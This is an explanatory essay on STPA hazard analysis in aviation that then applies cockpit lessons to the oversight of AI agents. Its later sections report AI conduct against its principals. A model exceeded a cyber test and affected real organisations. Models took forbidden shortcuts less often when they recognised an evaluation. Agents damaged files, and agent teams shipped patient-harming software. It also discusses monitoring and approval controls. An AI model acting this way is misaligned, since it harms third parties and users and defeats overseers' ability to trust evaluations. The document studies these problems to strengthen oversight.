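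The main example was software that guards against an engine stuck at high thrust on the ground. If the crew rejects a takeoff and one engine keeps pushing, the aircraft may run off the runway, so the software shuts that engine down. vanHoudt and Thomas, in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, list unsafe control actions for the shutdown command, including these, slightly reworded:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
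|---|---|
| Not given | The software does not shut down an engine that is stuck at high thrust during a rejected takeoff. |
| Given | The software shuts down an engine in flight. |
| Given | The software shuts down a healthy engine during landing, when the pilot needs reverse thrust. |
| Too late | The software shuts down the engine after the aircraft has passed V1. |
| Stopped too soon | The software stops giving the command before the engine has shut down. |

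The software would shut down an engine in flight if it wrongly determined that the aircraft was on the ground and also determined, rightly or wrongly, that the engine was stuck at high thrust. It could reach the second conclusion from feedback showing high actual thrust and low commanded thrust. The analyst then asks how this feedback could arise without a failure. One way is for the pilot to pull the levers back sharply. A jet engine takes time to slow down, so it briefly produces more thrust than the pilot has commanded.

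vanHoudt and Thomas report three catastrophic design flaws in systems that were already certified and flying. In one, three systems interact to shut down both engines if the pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions. Nothing has to fail. In another, a single failure affects several pieces of software in a complicated way and they shut down both engines in flight. The last requires two failures, whose combined effect is counterintuitive, and can shut down both engines during takeoff, flight or landing.

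The service reports described two similar events. In 2016, software of this kind shut down both engines of an aircraft, causing delays but no accident, and nobody took steps to prevent a recurrence. In 2018, it happened on another flight. That aircraft landed safely but was stuck on the runway because the crew could not restart the engines. Mechanics could not find the problem because no part had failed. An investigation eventually traced it to the software, and the response included a safety bulletin, new procedures and a software change. According to vanHoudt and Thomas, the flaws in both events exactly matched those STPA had revealed.

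In 2014 the engine manufacturer Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of a thrust-control system that had already passed its reviews and completed two years of flight tests. The analysis identified 30 additional causes of unsafe behaviour and led to several late design changes. The later shutdowns happened on other aircraft, whose systems did the same job but had been developed and approved without STPA.

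The 2014 analysis is in one way better evidence than the regulators' exercise, because it was done before the events happened. The regulators did not know about the events either, but Thomas had presented the case at a workshop in 2023. If he helped to teach the course, he could have unintentionally guided the participants towards the answer. The number of predictions an analysis makes also matters, since a long list is more likely to include the right one. Still, engineers would want to fix a flaw that can shut down both engines even if it has never done so.

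### What the survey can show

At the end of the project, the participants answered the questions that the early participants had written. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Question, shortened | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is STPA better at identifying critical assumptions about human factors? | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Does it add a capability for new technologies, such as autonomy and electric aircraft? | 87 | 0 | 13 |
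| Should safety assessments include it? | 87 | 0 | 13 |
| Will they include it in future? | 75 | 12 | 13 |
| Would it catch the 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice? | 69 | 6 | 25 |

The smallest group that could produce all of the published percentages is 16 people. With 16, the answers on the 737 MAX would be 11 yes, one no and four blank. The discussion of the accidents ran over time and some participants missed part of it, which would explain the blanks.

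Even so, the 69 per cent figure reflects opinions about what would have happened, from people who already knew why the aircraft had crashed. Analysts without that knowledge might have overlooked the importance of MCAS or the single sensor. The survey also asked some leading questions. The question about new technologies began with the claim that they were "well known to present new challenges beyond the capability of today's safety processes". Respondents who accepted that claim would have found it hard to say that current practice was good enough.

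Thomas and Van Houdt were not neutral authors either. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. They do acknowledge that the participants were the people who happened to be available, did not speak for their agencies, and did not try STPA on a full certification project. About 70 other FAA employees had given similarly favourable opinions after training classes since 2017, but this is more evidence of the same kind.

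The flaws the participants found are more persuasive evidence than their votes, but the project had no control group. A fairer test would have had another group re-examine the same systems with fault trees for the same number of hours.

Thomas and Van Houdt describe one study that came closer to this, a comparison Thomas reported in 2020. Separate teams of professionals analyzed a cooling system with STPA, fault tree analysis or failure modes and effects analysis, without knowing about the incidents that had occurred after the system entered service. Only STPA identified the critical design flaws, which included unsafe behaviour by the automation and mistaken assumptions about its operators. The published summary does not give the number of teams or the time they spent. If each method had only one team, the result could easily reflect the people rather than the method.

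### Comparisons with older methods

In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) studied the warnings for the electrical and flight control systems of the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. They found 126 unsafe control actions. Their analysis covered every hazard that an existing safety assessment had listed for the two systems, and added others.

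One scenario that Abrecht and colleagues added concerns ice on the rotor blades. If a main generator fails, the crew have to start a small auxiliary generator before the blade heaters can work. The older assessment recorded that wear could prevent the auxiliary generator from starting. In the added scenario, the auxiliary generator is able to start, but the crew acknowledge the warning about the main generator when they do not need the heaters, and do not think to start the auxiliary generator when ice becomes a danger later. This is an error of omission caused partly by a delay, like many of the automation surprises that pilots reported to Sarter and Woods.

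They also questioned how the assessment had graded its hazards. It considered the loss of altitude, heading and airspeed information separately, and classed each loss as marginal in poor visibility. A crew that lost several of these at once could fly into the ground. The grading made sense for independent failures, but one electrical fault or badly designed display might remove several kinds of information together.

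The results do not prove that STPA is more efficient. The older assessment covered the whole helicopter, while Abrecht and colleagues concentrated on two systems, and they say this difference in focus made a one-to-one comparison impossible. Leveson was also one of Abrecht's co-authors. Harkleroad and colleagues had pointed out in 2013 that, in such comparisons, an STPA team that can read the earlier analysis only has to find one more hazard to appear better. They had not found a double-blind comparison, in which neither team knew the other's results.

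Basnight's comparison with NASA's hazard study of a tilt-wing aircraft has a similar limit. The comparison shows that the study relied on a pilot's help without examining the mistakes she might make, but engineers could fix that by adding a human factors analysis to an older method. A stronger claim comes from Bell, the helicopter manufacturer, which used STPA alongside standard methods on a future aircraft. Its team had planned to add the STPA results to the standard functional hazard assessment, which lists an aircraft's functions and what happens if each is lost or malfunctions. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the team found that some complex behaviours did not fit the assessment's categories even after STPA had revealed them.

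Thomas and Van Houdt summarize 60 evaluations and uses of STPA in aviation, including Bell's, and nearly all are favourable. They chose these from a much larger number of publications, and teams that learn nothing from a new method have little reason to publish. The collection is useful as a list of what people have done with STPA, but it can't be used to estimate how often STPA fails to help.

### Time and skill

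McCafferty and Bumgardner, the flight testers who studied the model A320, give a more mixed account. They needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials before they felt comfortable applying STPA. Their analysis, which covered 33 commands and 73 unsafe control actions, took significantly longer than the usual hazard analysis for a flight test. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures, partly because they had left out most of these, which an earlier analysis had covered.

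They thought one of the main benefits was a shared understanding of the aircraft. The team members disagreed, for instance, about whether a roll command also moved the flaps. After they looked at the documents, the engineer who had written the software recalled that the instruction was in the code but someone had disabled it. The team could have held a false belief like this until the flight, however good its tables were.

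The team also found a possible problem when the pilot took back control from the automation. Somebody might have knocked the throttle while the guidance system was flying, and neither the throttle nor the flight display showed the throttle's position. Switching to manual control could then cause a sudden change in thrust. Because the design was almost fixed, the team addressed the problem with a procedure in which the pilot would note the throttle's position before handing control to the automation, and everyone would keep away from the throttle.

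By contrast, Thomas and Van Houdt say that the defence contractor L3Harris found relevant hazards six times faster with STPA than with standard techniques. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, because L3Harris measured hazards found per unit of time, while the flight testers compared the total time for each analysis. A team could find hazards faster and still take longer to finish if it found many more of them. However, L3Harris found it difficult to teach the method well without an expert instructor.

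The dependence on skill would matter less if different teams produced similar results. Harkleroad and colleagues expected similar results from the earlier steps, but not from writing the requirements, which takes detailed knowledge of the system. Thomas's later scenario templates make the preceding step, identifying scenarios, more systematic, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each scenario.

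### Risk without probabilities

STPA also doesn't estimate how likely an accident is. Harkleroad and colleagues pointed out that the FAA's safety management process requires such an estimate for new concepts in air traffic control. A manager who can afford only one of two changes would like to know which danger is more likely.

Abrecht and colleagues reply that assigning probabilities to software and human decisions "makes no technical sense". The double engine shutdowns show why they might think so. Suppose each engine fails independently with probability *p* on a given flight, and a flaw in shared software shuts down both with probability *q*. When both are small, the probability of losing both engines is approximately

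*p*² + *q*

If *p* is one in 100,000, then *p*² is one in 10 billion. If the flaw takes effect on only one flight in 10 million, it makes the loss of both engines about 1,000 times more likely than the independent failures alone would. An analyst who did not know about the flaw would calculate one in 10 billion and could not tell from the calculation that the answer was wrong.

STPA could reveal the flaw but would not give a value for *q*. Engineers might estimate it from flight data if they knew which lever movements and conditions triggered the shutdown. This is a good reason to use both kinds of analysis, as Harkleroad and colleagues recommend. Leaving out probability altogether is harder to defend, because the engineers will still have to decide which problems to fix first, and their guesses about likelihood will affect that decision whether or not they write them down.

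### Ranking the results

The number of results makes this decision difficult. In the analysis that Harkleroad and colleagues reviewed, the part on ground-based tools had 43 unsafe control actions and nine high-level constraints. Each constraint led to 30 to 60 requirements, or 270 to 540 in total. Some were duplicates, and the method had no direct way to find them or to detect contradictions between requirements. It also did not separate dangers the new tools would introduce from existing ones. Larger studies can produce thousands of requirements.

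Researchers at the University of Warwick and the University of Tokyo have tried to solve this with two ranking schemes, which they tested on plans for electric air taxis. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. Each unsafe control action gets a score from 1 to 20 for the worst loss it could cause, multiplied by a score for the importance of the controller. The scheme combines this with experts' separate ratings of how critical the action is and how easily someone could detect and control it. It gave high priority to 110 of the 318 unsafe control actions.

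The loss scores came from workshops with the UK Civil Aviation Authority and companies involved in air taxis, and some of them are debatable. Death of everyone involved scores 20, but a complete loss of customer satisfaction scores 16, more than serious damage to the aircraft (13) or minor injuries (10). The scheme scores each unsafe action by its worst possible outcome. In one of its examples, an aerodrome tells an air taxi with little battery left to hold for too long. The aircraft could run out of power and crash, so the action scores 20. Many other unsafe commands to an aircraft in flight could end the same way and score the same, so their ranking depends on the controller's importance and the experts' ratings.

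In the second scheme, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, rank the requirements. They combine the priority of the unsafe control action with a score for the requirement itself:

score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × regulatory gap + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost

A requirement gets a high score for type if it removes the cause through design and a low one if it relies on training. It also scores higher if existing regulations do not cover it and if it is quick and cheap to carry out.

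Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and two requirements address unsafe control actions of the same priority. A slow, expensive redesign that removes a confusing mode would score 0.4 if it counted as already covered by existing rules, which require predictable and unambiguous equipment. A quick, cheap training course that no regulation covers would score 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.6 and rank higher, although training is the less reliable remedy. Chen and colleagues assume that a cause covered by regulation is unlikely to occur. The Asiana accident gives reason to doubt this, because the crew made their mistake even though the mode display was correct.

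To make the rankings less subjective, both schemes use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with slightly different inputs. Chen and colleagues vary each factor by up to 10 per cent. In the example, the redesign would then score between 0.36 and 0.44 and the training between 0.54 and 0.66, so their order would never change. This would show that the ranking was stable, but it could still be wrong if the experts shared a mistaken belief about how pilots behave.

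The schemes still partly address the problem of volume. People using them must state why they rank one item above another, so a critic can challenge a particular score or weight. The results also contributed to CAP3141, a UK Civil Aviation Authority publication on the risks of air taxi operations. To test whether the rankings identify the most dangerous problems, researchers could apply the schemes to older systems with known service histories. The thrust-control software would be a good choice, because a sound ranking should put the flaws behind the engine shutdowns near the top.

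### What regulators accept

A company can already use STPA to help show that an aircraft is safe, but it has little official guidance on how much credit it will receive for the analysis. Thomas and Van Houdt reported in 2024 that the FAA had no guidance for applicants who wanted to submit an STPA and no specific criteria for staff reviewing one. In their publication, which is not FAA policy, they recommended trials on real applications, more training and, eventually, a requirement to analyze losses that can happen without failures.

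The standard process still centres on failures. The FAA revised its main safety assessment rule for large aeroplanes, 25.1309, in 2024. The rule requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable and not to result from a single failure. STPA can help with the second requirement. The Rolls-Royce analysis, for example, led to changes that the thrust-control system needed to comply with the rules on single failures. STPA cannot show by itself that an event is extremely improbable.

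Manufacturers usually follow two industry documents, ARP4754 for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761 for assessing their safety. Abrecht and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found ARP4761 treated the crew mainly as people who deal with failures and left software to a separate standard. The industry revised both documents in 2023. One participant in the FAA project suggested using STPA as a supplement on large airliners and thought it might have a larger role on smaller, lower-risk aircraft.

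STPA has some precedents for official credit. Embraer won acceptance of it as an alternative way to comply with an aviation cybersecurity standard. Abrecht and colleagues say that a US defence programme had approval to use STPA in its safety plan under MIL-STD-882. They argue that the method supports the standard's whole process, though only indirectly where the standard requires the severity and probability of each risk. In 2022, ICAO's Safety Management Panel received an overview of STPA as a way to improve current methods. The participants in the FAA project also thought it could strengthen the safety management systems that ICAO's Annex 19 describes.

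A company that uses STPA to find new dangers and reports them may face more questions and a longer certification than a competitor that did not look for them. Several participants said that companies therefore had little reason to share such results. Trials in which the company and the regulator agree in advance how to handle new findings could make companies less afraid to report them. Regulators could also use STPA to decide what to ask about a conventional application, although one FAA employee who had taken an earlier class was not sure how an oversight organisation would use it directly.

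Other industries also need qualified reviewers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a project on how its staff can learn to review STPA submissions independently.

The approval of trained controllers is less settled. EASA published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team, and proposed more detailed provisions in late 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. If a network changes in service, an analyst who studied what surrounds it on the assumption that it was fixed may have to repeat part of the STPA. The participants in the FAA project hoped that STPA could help to evaluate new technologies that lack the failure records needed to calculate a rate. STPA could give regulators a list of constraints that the rest of the aircraft must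 enforce, but regulators would still need tests to show that the limiters, displays and pilots can enforce them.

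## What cockpit experience implies for supervising AI

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. The person supervising one has a job rather like an airline pilot's, because she sets a goal, lets the agent work, and has to step in when something goes wrong. Some agents ask for her approval before certain actions, while others act first and she checks the results afterward.

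Five problems from the cockpit have close counterparts in supervising AI, though the evidence is much better for some than for others. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight of AI consists of either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments.

### Permissions that change without notice

The MD-88 captain climbed past his target altitude because the autopilot had changed mode a tenth of a second before he turned the wheel. Someone supervising an agent similarly has to keep track of its permissions, which determine the files, accounts and websites it can reach. Many agents offer an "always allow" choice with each request, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that this choice reduces interruptions but silently widens what the agent may do, so she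 may extend its permissions without realising it.

There is direct evidence that people choose automatic approval for the wrong reason. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that, before trying a new permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Only three said they read the prompts carefully. The sample was small and self-reported, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found something similar in 290 reports of agents damaging files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of the cases, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval. Some had done so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, since few people report a session in which nothing went wrong.

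Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Software that mistook fatigue for trust would give an agent more freedom when its supervisor was tired. Users can avoid some approval prompts by writing rules beforehand, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a permission set in advance may not suit a later situation.

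### Displays that show a status but not what comes next

The Asiana crew's annunciator correctly showed HOLD, but it did not show that their speed would keep falling. A person approving an agent's action needs to know what the action will do, but most prompts show only the command. In 31 of the file-damage reports, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge. One example is the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever instructions the script contains. Some tools preview changes to a file, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that these previews accompany the less common kinds of approval, while the usual prompt is a single line of raw command.

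A reassuring status can also stop people from looking further. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in two. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that the checks missed, even though the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

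Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a manager would learn little by asking an overseer how sure she was. The time spent on a task was a better guide, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence about how quickly scrutiny fades. Overall, participants did about equally well on silent defects before and after seeing a visible failure.

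### How long a person has to react

Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving and correct it. Anyone who relies on a person to stop an AI agent makes a similar assumption. If the agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand an action, the agent will have taken 15 more actions before she can decide whether to stop the first. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work well for agents because they can act faster than people and sometimes irreversibly.

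The evidence here comes more from incidents than from measurements. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute made before resuming them: real-time monitoring, tighter control of internet access, and a review of how it designs the tests.

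Real-time monitoring helps only if someone can stop a run soon enough. A safety assessment that relies on such monitoring should state how long a stop takes, including the time a person needs to understand what she is seeing, and how the engineers measured it.

Engineers can avoid the problem by making irreversible actions wait for a decision. But this brings back the approvals, and people can handle only so many. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers 500. A reviewer who did nothing else for eight hours would have less than a minute for each of the 500, so the second guard is not necessarily safer.

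### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practice the skills they will need when it fails. She called this an irony of automation. Aviation still has this problem. Pritchett, quoted by Aerospace America, notes that the FAA has issued a safety alert encouraging pilots to do more of the flying themselves. People who supervise AI likewise have to stay good enough at the work to judge how the AI does it.

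In the coding experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The advanced and beginner groups had only seven and six people respectively, but the result suggests that overseers need knowledge of the subject more than experience with the tool.

It is easier to show that skill helps people supervise agents than that using agents erodes that skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research from several fields and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". Some of this research is only distantly related to supervising an agent. One cited study measured weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is little evidence of whether those people would catch a mistake. To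 test the claim directly, researchers could plant errors in an agent's work and compare how many the same overseers catch in their first month and a year later.

### Who is responsible for the whole

In Basnight's tiltrotor, both pilots thought the computer was moving the pylons, so neither of them did. People supervising AI need to know who has to check the combined result and who can stop the work. Knowing this becomes harder when several agents share a task.

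The best evidence comes from teams made up entirely of agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One job was to write software that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27, at an average cost of

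(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which mattered more.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The next two models had gaps of about 35 points, and the two least capable had gaps of five points or less. But on another job, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points. A company therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave by testing one agent, or even the team on a different job.

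Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because someone else could deal with it. Psychologists described this in human bystanders in the 1960s. The teams tested the finished software less often than agents working alone, discovered less often that it would harm patients, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did. Across all the models, the single agent's 24-point advantage over the team shrank to four points once the researchers allowed for these differences in behaviour. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

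Neither group chats nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more, although the effect varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it did not lead them to test more.

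The study covered only Anthropic's models and included no human overseers. Its safety lead is still a useful example, because the lead had both the duty to check the result and the power to change it. The automatic hover mode proposed for electric aircraft would separate that duty from that power. A company whose staff watch several agents could likewise name one person who checks the combined result and can stop all the agents.

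### An agent whose permissions can change

STPA can turn these lessons into requirements. Suppose a company uses an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent normally works on a test copy of the database but sometimes gets access to the live one. The loss to prevent is the company being unable to serve its customers. The hazard, H-1, is that records the company needs are missing and nobody can restore them.

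At the top of the control structure, an administrator decides which database the agent can reach. Below him, an approver gives the agent its tasks and approves or denies the changes it proposes. She can also choose "always allow" to give standing approval for one kind of command, and can withdraw it later. Permission software between the agent and the databases lets a command through only if the agent has both access and approval. The databases return results to the agent, which reports to the approver, and the administrator sees a log of changes in access. The approver gets no feedback on which database the agent can currently reach.

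Two of her unsafe control actions are:

- UCA-1: The approver approves a deletion when the agent is working on the live database and no backup holds the records. [H-1]
- UCA-2: The approver leaves a standing approval for deletions in place after the agent has gained access to the live database. [H-1]

This scenario leads to UCA-2:

| Moment | What the agent can do | What the approver believes |
|---|---|---|
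| On Monday, after approving 20 similar deletions, she chooses "always allow". | It can delete records in the test copy without asking. | It can delete records only in the test copy, which is true. |
| On Tuesday night, the administrator gives the agent live access to repair an urgent fault. | It can delete live records without asking. | Nothing has changed. |
| On Wednesday, the agent goes back to removing duplicates and mistakes two customers with the same name for one. | It deletes a live record. | No prompt has appeared, so the agent is not doing anything important. |

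The permission software works as designed throughout, but the approver is wrong about what the agent can access. The administrator may also be wrong about how the agent's actions are approved, since he could reasonably assume that the approver still checks every deletion. An analyst who drew the two of them as a single "staff" box would miss this.

The permission software must therefore cancel every standing approval whenever the agent gains access to another database. Before the agent's next change, the software must also show the approver whether the change is reversible and which database it affects. A stronger remedy would be to keep deleted records for 30 days where the agent cannot reach them. A mistaken deletion would then do little harm if someone noticed it within that period, whatever the approver believed.

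A model checker could search the permission software for any other sequence of events that leaves the agent with live access and a standing approval while the approver thinks the agent is confined to the test copy.

The requirement would not catch a series of steps that are each acceptable but harmful together. An agent might copy records into a shared folder and later make the folder public, with permission for each step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment on such cases, in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval displays. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed them in chronological order and the other linked them to show their combined consequences. Engineers could compare versions of the new prompt in the same way. They would need to include legitimate requests, as this experiment did, because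 otherwise a display that made people refuse everything would seem effective.

### Advice for air traffic controllers

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) start from the exchanges between a person and a machine instead of from commands. In the abstract, they describe their example as an AI assistant for military command and control, but the one they develop is an imaginary assistant for air traffic controllers. They based it on an incident in December 2023, in which a busy controller missed a chance to let an aircraft with a fuel emergency land earlier.

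In their method, the analyst draws the person and the machine as two loops that each observe, orient, decide and act, and marks every point where one passes information to the other. For each exchange, she asks how the machine's output could be unacceptable, for example by being inaccurate, biased or too sensitive to small changes in the input. She also asks whether the person will use the output as the designers intended.

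The assistant in the example recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request. If the order keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues trace both reactions to possible causes in the software, such as unfamiliar data or oversensitivity to small changes. One fix for oversensitivity is to require a larger change before the output switches. If a light turned green above 55 per cent and red below 45, a reading that varied between 49 and 51 would not make it flicker.

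The method should prompt useful questions early in a design, but Larwood and colleagues tested it only on this invented case. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype, built by a European project, that does a similar job. It numbers the aircraft in the order they should use a single runway and updates the numbers when, for instance, one aircraft flies faster than expected. Arrows appear beside aircraft whose place has changed, but some participants in the first trial missed them. Kirwan and colleagues also considered what would happen if the link to the controller's screen failed. The screen would keep showing an old order, and the controller would need another way to know it was out of date.

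### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an autopilot, a language model has no list of modes, and its behaviour may depend on any detail of its instructions or the documents it reads. The cockpit lessons therefore apply best to the programmed parts around the model, such as permissions, approvals and stop switches. They help less with a model that pursues the wrong goal while staying within its permissions.

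Airline pilots also train and qualify on a particular type of aircraft. Anyone can supervise an AI agent without a licence, and the developer may replace the underlying model after a few months. An overseer's mental model can then be out of date even if she learned the old system well.

The right answer is also often less clear than in a cockpit. A pilot who flies through her assigned altitude has plainly made a mistake, but people disagree about which of an agent's actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports that reviewers who labelled 125 actions had an agreement score of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, that score means they agreed about 76 per cent of the time. Designers who tell an agent to ask about "risky" actions therefore cannot expect to satisfy everyone.

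The most serious difference from an autopilot is that some AI models may behave differently because they have recognised a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an exercise that tempted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line stating that the exercise measured agents' behaviour. The post calls these results very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of the related Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, and criticises the company for not explaining how this changed the model's behaviour.

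UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

This matters when engineers use simulator trials to check a loss scenario, because a good result might show only that the agent behaves well in simulators. That is a reason to set requirements that hold whatever the agent does, such as the one that cancels standing approvals, and to keep checking agents after they enter service.

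### Is a human overseer a real safeguard?

Pritchett's evidence suggests that pilots are a safeguard. She says that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights and that crews usually deal with it quietly. Accident statistics leave out these successes. But she also considers people poor at watching for rare failures, and she criticises automation that cannot detect its own limits and signal that it needs help.

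These views are compatible, because a malfunction that a crew can see and has practised for is much easier to handle than one that leaves the displays looking normal. In the coding experiment, participants likewise readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but missed most of the silent defects. A human overseer is therefore a reasonable safeguard against problems that the system makes visible in time, but a weak one against the rest.

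Adding overseers may help less than it seems. If one reviewer catches 39 per cent of silent defects, as in the experiment, two working independently would catch 1 − 0.61², or about 63 per cent. But two people who each know the other is checking may both check less carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues think current agents weaken oversight by flooding people with prompts and giving them more material than they can follow. They still support oversight and recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help people catch up after their attention has wandered, and rotating overseers before they tire. The pauses would have to be rare, or people would dismiss them like any other prompt.

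The dispute over a US strike in Iran shows that having a human involved can do little to settle what went wrong. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab and its grounds. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026).

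*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show that the human was an effective safeguard. A CAST analyst would want to know what that person saw, whether the display gave the age of the images, how many other targets were waiting, and how much time there was to question this one. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot say how much the software contributed.

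US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A second check could catch an old image if it used newer information. If both systems relied on the same outdated records, they would probably make the same mistake, much as a flaw in shared software can shut down two healthy engines.

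The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, though it exempts military ones. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, resist relying too much on the system, interpret its output, and override or disregard it. They object that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at each decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

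Companies could use the extra time to measure which errors their overseers catch. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) offers one design. People completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on websites that used manipulative tricks. A company could add a third condition, with the agent working alone, and plant errors of known severity in all three. If the agent did as much damage with an overseer as without one, the company would have to stop counting the overseer as a safeguard.
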